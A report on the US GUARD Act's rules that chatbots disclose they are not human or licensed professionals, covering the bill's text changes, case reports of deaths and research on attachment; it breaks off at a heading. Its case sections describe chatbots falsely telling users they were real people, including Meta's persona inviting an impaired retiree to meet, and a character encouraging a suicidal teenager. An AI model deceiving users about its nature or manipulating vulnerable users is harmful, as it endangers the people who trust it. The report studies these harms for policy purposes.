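# The GUARD Act's rule that chatbots disclose they are not human and not licensed professionals

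## What the bill requires and how its text changed

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which compose a new reply each time instead of picking one from a script, so they can talk about almost anything. Many people use them for writing, programming or looking things up. Others talk to them as friends, romantic partners or counsellors, and some companies build products for that purpose. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a lasting personal relationship or emotional interaction, usually with a consistent name and character. Users can form an attachment, or emotional bond, to an AI companion. Researchers measure attachment by asking, for example, whether users turn to the chatbot for comfort or would miss it. Attachment becomes emotional dependence when users struggle without the chatbot or neglect other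 people for it.

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), or "Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue" Act, is a US Senate bill on chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 28 October 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. Most of the bill, and most of the argument over it, concerns a ban on AI companions for anyone under 18, age checks to enforce the ban, and new crimes for companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual conversations or push them towards suicide. When the Judiciary Committee took up the bill, Hawley mentioned the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old whose mother had testified that the chatbots he used were designed "to seem human", as K-12 Dive reported.

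Section 5(c) of the bill addresses that last complaint by requiring two notices. They would apply to every chatbot available to the public, whether or not it is a companion chatbot. The non-human notice would tell users that the chatbot is an AI system and not a human being. The non-professional notice would tell them that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional.

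The bill has two versions. Hawley filed the introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025). The committee then replaced everything after the opening formula, and the Senate printed this reported text on 11 May 2026 under the old title, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The committee's website has a cleaner copy of the new section 5(c) in Hawley's amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

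### Section 5(c), clause by clause

At the start of each conversation, the chatbot must "clearly and conspicuously disclose" that it is an AI system and not a human being. Neither version of the bill defines "clearly" or "conspicuously" or prescribes any wording. A company could presumably comply with a banner above the text box, a pop-up the user has to dismiss, or a sentence in the chatbot's opening message. The clause does not address voice products, whose users may never look at a screen.

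The next clause requires companies to program the chatbot so that it does not claim to be human "or otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks whether it is. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "when asked by a user" applies to both prohibitions or only to the second. If it applies to both, a companion chatbot playing a nurse from Ohio may describe itself as a woman until a user asks whether it is human. If it applies only to the second, that description is already a violation. The bill makes no exception for role play and gives no test for telling a sincere question from one asked as part of a story. The standard is also hard for developers to meet, because the bill defines a chatbot as software whose responses are "not fully predetermined" but requires them to prevent one particular response entirely.

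The bill also prohibits a chatbot from representing, "directly or indirectly", that it is a licensed professional, whether or not anyone asks. It names therapists, physicians, lawyers and financial advisors, then adds "or other professional", which leaves the list open. Because of the word "indirectly", a chatbot could break the rule without claiming outright to hold a licence. For example, a character with a doctor's title who talks about seeing patients could violate it.

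The last disclosure, the non-professional notice, must say that the chatbot does not provide "services" in medicine, law, finance or psychology, and must refer users to a licensed professional "for such advice". The shift from "services" to "advice" is a little awkward because general chatbots regularly answer medical and legal questions, and the notice would appear alongside those answers. The notice is required whatever the subject of the conversation, so someone who wants a soup recipe would get the same notice as someone who describes chest pain. A hospital that offered the public an open-ended chatbot for medical questions would have to state that the chatbot provides no medical services, unless the product fell within the exemption for narrow tools described below.

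Chatbots must give this notice at the start of each conversation and again "at reasonably regular intervals", which the bill does not define.

### What the committee changed

The committee left three of these four duties almost unchanged. It changed the timing of the non-human notice and much of the text around section 5(c).

| Provision | Introduced text (28 October 2025) | Reported text (11 May 2026) |
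|---|---|---|
| Non-human notice | Start of each conversation, then every 30 minutes | Start of each conversation only |
| Claiming to be human when asked | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Posing as a licensed professional | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Non-professional notice | Start of each conversation, then at "reasonably regular intervals" | Same |
| Chatbots under section 5(c) | Those available to users | Those publicly available to end consumers |
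| User accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Attorney General's rulemaking | Any rules necessary to carry out the Act | Rules necessary to carry out section 5 or 6 and the Act's amendments to criminal law, with no requirement that the Act does not expressly authorize |
| Attorney General's subpoena power | Express | Not mentioned |

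The introduced text would have required chatbots to repeat both notices throughout a long conversation, but the reported text requires them to repeat only the notice about professional services.

The public record does not show why the committee dropped the 30-minute interval. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported that the committee adopted the amendment during its session on 30 April 2026 and released it only afterwards. The article notes that the interval was removed but gives no reason. Senator Hawley's amendment includes no explanation. Committees often publish a written report explaining a bill's purpose, but the *GUARD Act* page of the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us lists this bill as reported "Without written report". The announcement from Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), mentions both notices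 but not how often they appear.

Hawley came closest to explaining the changes when he called the bill's approach "very modest" and said that the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader", a general remark that Joe Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. A wish to narrow the bill would fit the smaller scope of the age checks and the tighter limits on rulemaking. It fits less well with the committee's decisions to raise the penalties and keep the recurring non-professional notice. A worry that repeated notices annoy people or stop working would have applied to both notices. The reported objections were mostly about other matters. According to Roll Call, the industry group NetChoice attacked the collection of identity documents, and Senator Alex Padilla, who voted for the bill, had concerns about data privacy and security. Nobody in the article discusses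 the notices.

Many summaries still describe the old 30-minute rule. The first version of Allison Mollenkamp's Roll Call story, *Ban on kids' companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee*, went out to other news sites on the day of the vote with the old interval and the old $100,000 penalty. Roll Call later updated its own copy, but the syndicated copy did not change. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* also describes notices every 30 minutes, along with identity checks for every American chatbot user. A hurried reader can also misread the official print, because it shows all of the deleted text, including the 30-minute clause, before the new text.

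Other summaries describe the rule imprecisely. Duball writes that providers must tell users "before and during interactions" that they are not dealing with a human or a licensed professional, but the reported text requires that timing only for the notice about licensed professionals. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, describes the notices as a duty of AI companions, though the text applies them to all public chatbots.

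### How many notices a user would see

In a three-hour conversation, the introduced text would require six notices that the chatbot is not human, at minutes 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150, while the reported text would require one, at minute 0.

The non-professional notice is harder to count because the company chooses how often it appears. If the company chose once an hour, the user would be told at minutes 0, 60 and 120 that the chatbot does not provide therapy, and would be told once that it is not a person.

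If the same user has ten five-minute conversations, both texts require ten non-human notices. The committee's change makes no difference for people who have only short conversations.

The two texts differ most for a thread that stays open. A user might return to the same companion for ten minutes every evening for two weeks, always continuing in the same window. Neither text defines "conversation". The reported text requires only one notice, on the first evening, if the whole thread is one conversation, but fourteen if each evening's return begins a new one. The introduced text was also ambiguous, since it did not specify whether the 30 minutes meant time on the clock or time in use. If only time in use counts, the 140 minutes of talk would require five notices, at minutes 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120.

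The introduced text based the number of notices on time spent, with a minimum of one per conversation, while the reported text bases it only on the number of conversations. The requirement therefore depends much more on the meaning of "conversation", which the bill does not define. A company that wanted to show few notices could give each character one endless thread, and it would have a fair argument that it was following the law. The people most likely to keep such a thread going are those who treat the chatbot as a continuing companion, so they would see the fewest notices per hour of use.

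A regulator or a court could close the gap by reading "conversation" narrowly, for instance by treating a new login or a break of several hours as the start of a new one, but the bill doesn't require that reading.

### Who has to comply

The notice rules apply to any "artificial intelligence chatbot", which the reported text defines as software that generates responses that are not fully predetermined, and that accepts open-ended input and adapts its output to it. The definition covers both general assistants and companion apps. The introduced text also included the phrase "new expressive content", which the committee removed.

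Both texts exempt narrow tools that meet two conditions. A tool's responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", another phrase the bill leaves undefined, and it must be unable to respond on topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". An airline's booking assistant that can discuss only flights would probably qualify. The same assistant built on a general language model might not if a determined customer could get it to write a poem, because the exemption depends on what the software can do rather than on its intended purpose.

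The reported text also narrows who is covered. The introduced text applied to anyone who owned, operated or made a chatbot available to individuals in the United States, while the reported text applies to whoever makes one "publicly available to end consumers". An assistant that a firm runs only for its own staff seems to fall outside the new wording.

The age checks have a different scope. The introduced text would have required every chatbot user in the country to have an account and a verified age. The reported text requires this only of people who use AI companions, a term it redefines. Under the new definition, an AI companion simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. It may show persistent signs of affection towards the user or engage with the user's "emotional disclosures". Or it may keep up a persistent persona and present itself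 as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The introduced definition was based on what a product was designed to encourage, while the new one is based on how the chatbot behaves. A general assistant that responds warmly, week after week, to someone confiding about a divorce could arguably meet it.

Section 5(c) requires both AI companions and other chatbots to give the notices, but the distinction between them affects who sees the notices. Neither version of the bill lets minors use AI companions. If the age checks work, only adults will see the non-human notice on companions, and minors will see it only on other chatbots. The bill's findings, its opening list of reasons for the law, focus throughout on harm to children, yet the notices on companions would reach only adults and any teenagers who get past the checks.

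### Penalties, rules and timing

A company that left out a notice would face a civil suit. The bill's criminal offences concern sexual material and the encouragement of suicide or violence, and do not cover violations of section 5(c). The US Attorney General could ask a federal court to order compliance, award restitution and impose a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation.

The bill does not make clear enough what counts as one violation. It provides that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation", which is circular. If every missing notice counts, a company that failed to show the non-human notice in 1,000 conversations would face a maximum penalty of $250 million, enough to put a small developer out of business. If the violation is the faulty design, the maximum is $250,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

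State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, but only for an injunction (a court order to stop the violation or comply), not for the bill's penalties. Neither text gives users a right to sue. States may keep enforcing their own laws if those are "at least as protective" of chatbot users, so a state rule that required more frequent notices would remain enforceable.

The committee also limited the Attorney General's power to issue regulations. The introduced text allowed any rules necessary to carry out the Act. The reported text bars rules that impose a requirement the Act does not "expressly" authorize or that address AI systems more generally. An Attorney General who wanted to restore the 30-minute notice would therefore have a weak case, because the Act now authorizes the non-human notice only at the start of a conversation. A rule defining "reasonably regular intervals"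 for the non-professional notice looks safer, since the text already requires repeating that notice. A rule defining "conversation" would be easier to defend than the first but harder than the second.

The revised text also adds a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part of the law, the rest would remain in force. The notices would therefore survive a ruling against the age checks, which critics oppose on free-speech grounds. Under both texts, the law takes effect 180 days after enactment, so a bill signed on 31 December 2026 would bind companies from 29 June 2027.

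### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22-0 on 30 April 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported it to the full Senate on 11 May, and it went onto the Senate's legislative calendar as No. 406. The calendar lists bills that the Senate may take up, but listing a bill does not schedule a vote on it. By then the number of cosponsors had grown from five to nineteen.

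That placement is the last action listed in the wtfvote.us history. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on 29 June 2026, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critical commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. As of December 2026, the bill has little time left, because it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

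The companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8623, contains the older rule. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, leads the bill with Blake Moore, a Utah Republican. Representative Foushee's office (2026) announced it on 30 April, the day of the Senate committee's vote. The draft on Moore's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), is time-stamped 28 April, two days before the Senate committee rewrote its own bill. That probably explains why the draft matches the introduced Senate text in substance. The draft requires the non-human notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, applies age checks to all chatbots, and sets the penalty at $100,000. The Senate bill no longer has the 30-minute rule, so summaries that mention it are correct only for the House bill.

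Both chambers must pass identical wording before a bill can go to the president, so the interval could still return. The chambers have struggled to agree on children's online safety. Duball notes that earlier Senate-approved bills on the subject stalled in the House after amendments there cost them bipartisan support. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own child safety package, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that it differed from the Senate's versions of some of the same measures. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had introduced another chatbot bill in the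 week of the GUARD Act vote, based on family accounts and parental controls instead of age verification.

The website wtfvote.us lists a different *GUARD Act*, S. 2544, so it helps to check the number when looking up Hawley's bill. S. 2544 is a crime bill from Senator Katie Britt, who also cosponsors Hawley's bill. Britt's bill is on the same Senate calendar, as No. 317.

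## Case reports: the harms the notices are meant to prevent

A non-human notice gives the user one fact, so its value depends partly on whether the user already knows it. If a user believes that a person is typing the replies, the notice contradicts that false belief. But a user may also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without being deceived, talking to it every night and neglecting other people for it while knowing that it is software. The notice might still help this user, perhaps by interrupting a long session, but the user would learn nothing new from it.

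The bill requires the same notice for both kinds of user. Reporters and lawyers have documented three deaths in enough detail to consider what the notice would have added. One is a fairly clear case of deception. The other two look more like dependence, although it is harder to establish what the teenagers believed than either label suggests.

### What parents told the Senate

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Megan Garcia, a lawyer and the mother of Sewell Setzer III, testified. The written *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) accuses Character.AI, the company whose app Sewell used, of designing chatbots "to blur the line between human and machine". Garcia told the senators that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said it was not human or that he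 needed to talk to a human who could help.

That complaint comes close to a request for a non-human notice, but Garcia had in mind a reply to a child in crisis, whereas a banner appears at minute 0 or minute 30 regardless of what the child has just written. Her testimony ends with six requests to Congress, including age checks, crisis protocols, a ban on "romantic or sensual" output to children and access for parents to their children's data, but none is for a notice.

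A mother from East Texas, who testified as Doe (2025), described suing the same company for endangering the physical and mental health of her son, who has autism.

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing. The sponsors have argued mainly for its ban on AI companions for minors and have said much less about what the notices should achieve. They came closest to stating a purpose when Hawley spoke in committee about chatbots designed "to seem human", which suggests a concern with deception. The bill's structure also suggests this. The ban deals with children's attachment by taking the product away from them, whereas the notices leave the product in place, cover chatbots of every kind and come with a prohibition on claiming to be human. The notices therefore seem meant mainly to keep people of any age from mistaking software for a person. But the death Hawley cited in support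 of the bill was Sewell's, and it is doubtful that Sewell mistook the chatbot for a person.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025 after setting out to meet a woman who did not exist. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz reconstructed what happened from the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked a dementia screening.

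On Facebook Messenger he messaged "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta, Facebook's owner, had created. The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and suggested they meet. He asked it several times whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied, and later gave him a street address in New York and a door code. His wife and daughter, who did not know whom he planned to visit, tried to talk him out of the trip. He left in the dark to catch a train, fell on the way and died after three days on life support.

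Meta had labelled the chatbot as AI. Text at the top of the conversation read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared under the persona's name in a smaller font. The profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

A notice at the start of the conversation would therefore have repeated a fact already on the screen, but more clearly. "Messages are generated by AI" leaves some room to believe that a woman in New York is using software to write them, while the bill's wording, "not a human being", rules that out. The bill also requires the notice to be clear and conspicuous, and it is hard to describe two small letters or a line that scrolls away as either. It is impossible to know whether a plainer sentence would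 have registered with a man in Wongbandue's condition.

If the conversation took place in one sitting, it could have ended before the first 30-minute repeat of the notice was due. The whole transcript is about a thousand words, which takes perhaps five minutes to read. Horwitz does not report how much time passed between the messages, and if they stretched over days, the number of repeats would have depended on how a regulator counted the 30 minutes.

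Another part of section 5(c) fits the case much better. Wongbandue asked the question that the bill anticipates, when the answer mattered to him, and the chatbot answered falsely. Both versions of the bill prohibit that reply. His daughter Julie complained about the same exchange. She told Horwitz that without the words "I am real", he would "probably" have been deterred from believing that someone was waiting for him. That is a relative's judgment about a man she knew well, and it doesn't mention the label.

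Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. The company confirmed the authenticity of its internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict such claims. Four months after Wongbandue died, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real. Horwitz mentions no lawsuit over the death, so the account is based on the transcript, the family's recollections and Meta's document rather than a court's findings.

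### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. The app offers millions of characters, most of them created by users, and a language model writes what they say. Sewell talked mainly to one that played Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in the television series *Game of Thrones*. Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, reports that the conversations took place almost daily and many were sexual, while Sewell gave up basketball, got into trouble at school and withdrew from his family.

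The notice he saw read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" It is quoted in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project filed for Garcia in federal court that October. According to the complaint, the company deliberately made this line hard to see, and the product then contradicted it. Barron also describes small type, and adds that the app showed three dots in a bubble before each reply, as a phone does while a person is typing.

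The line falls short of a non-human notice because it tells users only that the characters' statements are fiction, which would also be true if a person were writing them. The complaint alleges that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. Garcia's lawyers tested the app in August 2024 with an account registered to a 13-year-old, and a character called "Mental Health Helper" said it was a real person and not a bot. The test is evidence of what the app could produce six months after Sewell's death, but it doesn't establish what his characters told him.

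The complaint alleges that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys "was not real". Some early press coverage reported instead that he knew he was talking to a language model and grew attached anyway. His journal is better evidence than either, but it doesn't fully support either account. He wrote that he was grateful for "not being lonely" and for his "life experiences with Daenerys". In another entry, he wrote that he and the character both became depressed when they were apart. After his parents confiscated his phone, a few days before he died, he wrote that he would "shift to Westeros", the fictional world of the series.

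These entries suggest that he thought of Daenerys as someone in another world that he hoped to reach, not as a real person typing messages to him. A statement that the chatbot is an AI system and not a human being does not clearly contradict that idea. A boy could accept that software wrote the messages and still feel that the character existed somewhere.

A notice at the start of each conversation would have removed any doubt about whether a human was typing. Sewell would probably have learned little else from it that wasn't in the existing line. One of the company's investors said in 2023 that users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. At that rate, the introduced text would have required four notices a day, and the reported text one, if each day's session counted as a new conversation. Sewell's hours are not public. The three extra notices would have added no new information,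 so any benefit would have had to come from interrupting his absorption in the story. Some researchers argue that such reminders may deepen a lonely user's distress.

Sewell had also received stronger messages than a notice. Barron reports that in September 2023 Sewell told a therapist-style character he was thinking of suicide, and it urged him to talk to family or friends or to contact a hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand." The Daenerys character also tried to dissuade him when he wrote openly about suicide, but when he wrote about "coming home" to the character, it encouraged him, including in their last conversation. A fixed notice would have had to compete with replies that addressed him by name and in character.

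Garcia's lawyers quote a Google research paper that lists both of the company's founders as authors. It found that people extend social expectations to humanlike chatbots "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". The lawyers cite this to show that the company knew the risk, but the finding also counts against relying on a notice to prevent attachment. The lawyers also list eight safer designs. One is more prominent disclaimers, and most of the others would make the chatbot less humanlike, for instance by removing the typing dots, the "um"s and the word "I".

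In court, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech. NBC News' *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide* reported that, in the week of the lawsuit, the company announced a revised disclaimer saying that the AI is not a real person. In a statement to the podcast Machines Like Us for the episode *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?*, the company listed a notification about time spent and "prominent disclaimers" that a character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for facts or advice. By its own account, Character.AI has given users something close to both of the GUARD Act's notices since late 2024.

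### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, less than three months after she started talking to a Character.AI chatbot named Hero. Her parents sued on the day of the Senate hearing. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) draws on 300 pages of her conversations. Juliana told Hero that her friends left her out and, later, that she intended to end her life. Hero's replies were sympathetic and optimistic, and suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and keep an appointment with a therapist. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot also pressed her to keep returning to the app, which never directed her to help or alerted anyone. Character.AI did not add a pop-up with a suicide prevention line until about October 2024.

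The Post does not report what notice Juliana saw. Sewell used the same app during the same months, so the app probably showed her the same line about characters making things up.

There is less evidence of her beliefs than of Sewell's. Her journal repeated the phrase "I will shift", which also appears in his. Her family's lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), wrote that she "appears to have believed" she could exist in the reality that Character.AI had created. The chats lend some support to this inference, since Futurism quotes a message from Hero about other versions of the two of them living "in a completely different world". But the idea of shifting between realities comes from an online community and doesn't depend on chatbots, so the shared phrase alone doesn't show that either teenager learned it from the app.

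If Juliana did believe this, a non-human notice would not have addressed that belief, for the same reason as with Sewell; otherwise, it would have told her what she already knew. Repeating it every 30 minutes would only have interrupted her. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, described a different failure to the Post: "She needed a human to know". The notices in section 5(c) would appear only on the child's screen. Juliana's parents told CBS News that they had carefully monitored her life online but had never heard of the app.

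A third family's suit, filed the same day, has the clearest evidence that a user depended on chatbots while knowing what they were. A New York girl whom the court papers call Nina survived a suicide attempt after her mother decided to block Character.AI. In a letter written before the attempt, which the Post quotes from the complaint, Nina said that "those ai bots made me feel loved" and gave her an escape into another world. She already called them AI bots, so she would have learned nothing new from a notice at any point in a conversation.

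### What the courts decided

No court has decided whether Character.AI caused either death. The furthest any of these cases got was a May 2025 order in Garcia's suit, which allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. One surviving claim, under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, relied partly on characters that "insist they are real people". The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that such statements are part of the game's content, not marketing. The GUARD Act would face the same dispute, because it has no exception for role play.

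Garcia's case never reached trial because Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days, until spring 2026, to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

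ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* includes the Peralta suit among them. The Social Media Victims Law Center had also listed four suits besides Garcia's by September 2025: Juliana's, Nina's, a second from Colorado and one on behalf of two Texas families. The parties did not immediately disclose the settlement terms. Because of the settlements, no judge or jury in these cases will decide whether the small line of text was an adequate warning.

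### How far single cases can go

A well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happened. Wongbandue's transcript does this for deception. It contains, in order, the invitation, his question, the false answer and the address. He then packed a suitcase. How the harm happened is less certain for the two teenagers. The chats and journals show intense attachment and despair, but not which led to the other. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, which the complaint blames on the app. Juliana was already feeling isolated when she began confiding in Hero.

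Case reports are almost no help in estimating how common a harm is. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Nobody has verified these complaints, and it is unclear how many users they should be compared with; Character.AI alone had about 20 million in 2025. The figure could be too high, because publicity encourages people to blame a chatbot for troubles with other causes, but it could as easily be far too low, because families may not know what a relative told a chatbot. Montoya did not learn until 2025, more than a year after her daughter Juliana's death, that Juliana had told a chatbot she was suicidal.

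We also can't tell from a case what would have happened under a different notice. Reporters and lawyers find their cases by looking for harm, so we can't conclude that labels don't work just because all three users had, or probably had, some kind of label on the screen. Reuters would have had no reason to report on someone who noticed the letters "AI" under Big sis Billie's name, understood them and closed the window. Estimating how many such people there are requires comparing users who see a notice with similar users who don't.

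## Surveys and users' accounts: knowing it is a machine and attaching anyway

Nina, the New York girl who wrote that AI bots made her feel loved, knew they were machines. Surveys and users' posts suggest that most people who become attached to companion chatbots know this too. It is less clear what else they believe, such as whether the software has feelings.

### Three beliefs about a chatbot

A user might believe that a human is typing the replies, that the chatbot has conscious experiences, or that it can care about the user. Someone who is certain that no human is involved may still think the chatbot gets lonely when they log off. The GUARD Act's non-human notice contradicts only the first of these beliefs. New York's law on companion chatbots requires a reminder that also tells users the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026).

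Few companion users seem to think a human is writing the replies. In recent experiments, 98 to 99 percent of participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot as a chatbot, and people who have talked to the same character for months on an app sold as AI have had far more chances to work it out. People can know this and still form a bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research on the one-sided relationships that audiences form with television personalities and fictional characters.

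Whether users think the chatbot is conscious is harder to establish, because surveys often measure degrees of humanlikeness. Hwang and colleagues asked 303 users of AI companions about chatbots' capacity for experience (feelings such as fear, pain and joy) and agency (planning, memory and self-control). They then recruited 110 of these users to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. Perceived agency was among the factors most strongly linked to the chatbot's psychological impact, which included attachment. A user can attribute agency to a chatbot while knowing it is not human. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it.

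Belief in the chatbot's care is easier to see in what users write. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, another companion app. Some users expected care from the chatbot, returned to it repeatedly for support and lost confidence in their own judgment. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5 percent (12 conversations), so most conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no observable harm.

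The words users choose for a chatbot are weaker evidence, because a user can give it the role of partner without holding any view about its inner life. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite a survey in which 88 percent of 145 Replika users called their chatbot their "partner".

Some attachment to chatbots may come from habit rather than from any belief about them. Smith and colleagues recount that in the 1960s, people who typed to ELIZA, a simple program that rephrased their sentences as a therapist might, felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Later experiments found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without thinking about it. A notice can correct a false belief, but its effect on such a habit is less clear.

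### What teenagers write on Reddit

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for the same pattern among teenagers. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on stated ages and mentions of parents, teachers and exams. The model then extracted quotations, and the researchers kept the 17,053 that matched the original posts word for word. These came from 3,930 posts by 3,523 writers. Software grouped the quotations by similarity, and two researchers reviewed the groups and arranged them into 53 topics and seven themes.

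The researchers conclude that knowing the AI was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". They paraphrase the posts they cite to protect the writers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Another described a character that acted upset on hearing that the user would be away for a while. A third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

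Accounts of grief are especially good evidence that users know their companions are software. One user described a character as dead after a model update changed its personality, and someone who blames an update for a death plainly understands what the character is. People who mourned the companion app Soulmate when it closed understood this too. Scientific American reports that users realised a few days ahead that the app was in trouble and had time to say goodbye to their companions. Some of them reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

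Namvarpour and colleagues attribute these reactions to "perceived reciprocity." The chatbot responds to what the user has just written, appears to remember their shared past, and has a stable personality, so the user feels that someone is there. None of this requires the user to believe the chatbot is human. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that companions engage people's impulse to look after others as well as their need for comfort. That could explain the guilt, since a user who feels responsible for a character may feel bad about leaving it. If these explanations are right, a developer could reduce guilt more directly by stopping characters from acting hurt when users leave than by disclosing that they are not human. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend this change, but the GUARD Act's notice provisions do not require it.

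The study cannot show how common such feelings are, because its keyword filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, and its instructions for extracting quotations gave priority to dependence and difficulty stopping. No one verified the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, the researchers' labels agreed with about 95 percent of the posts the model marked as a teenager's, but those labels were also based on the posts' content.

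### Who fares worst on Character.AI

The Reddit posts also have no comparison with teenagers who use chatbots without becoming attached. For adults, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of Character.AI users. It surveyed 1,131 Americans who used the app, 237 of whom donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* later published the study, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

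Only 11.8 percent of the participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0 percent described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, whether the researchers identified it from participants' stated main reason, their descriptions of the relationship or the chats they donated.

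Among the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, the gap in well-being was larger for those who used them intensively and for those who confided a lot. Neither pattern appeared when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions instead, so the evidence about who fares worst comes only from the first group.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided in them more. But the link between companionship use and low well-being was about equally strong for people with small and large social circles. In the paper's regressions, intense use went with higher well-being, most strongly among people with few close contacts. Stanford HAI wrote the opposite in its summary, that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks.

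All of these associations were measured at a single point in time, so they can't show whether companion chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people seek them out and tell them more. The donated chats give some support to the second explanation. Of the conversations in which users confided most, 60.8 percent dealt with emotional distress and 18.0 percent with suicidal thoughts, and people presumably had many of these troubles already.

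Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who kept up social use of the chatbots had somewhat lower well-being, even after allowing for how they had felt at the start. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of the difference. However, the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced time with people or made up for a lack of it. Each indirect effect they tested was also very small, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation.

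Some of the unhappiest users also confide the most in chatbots. The notice required by the GUARD Act could help or harm them a good deal, even if it has no effect on the average user.

### The argument that reminders are risky

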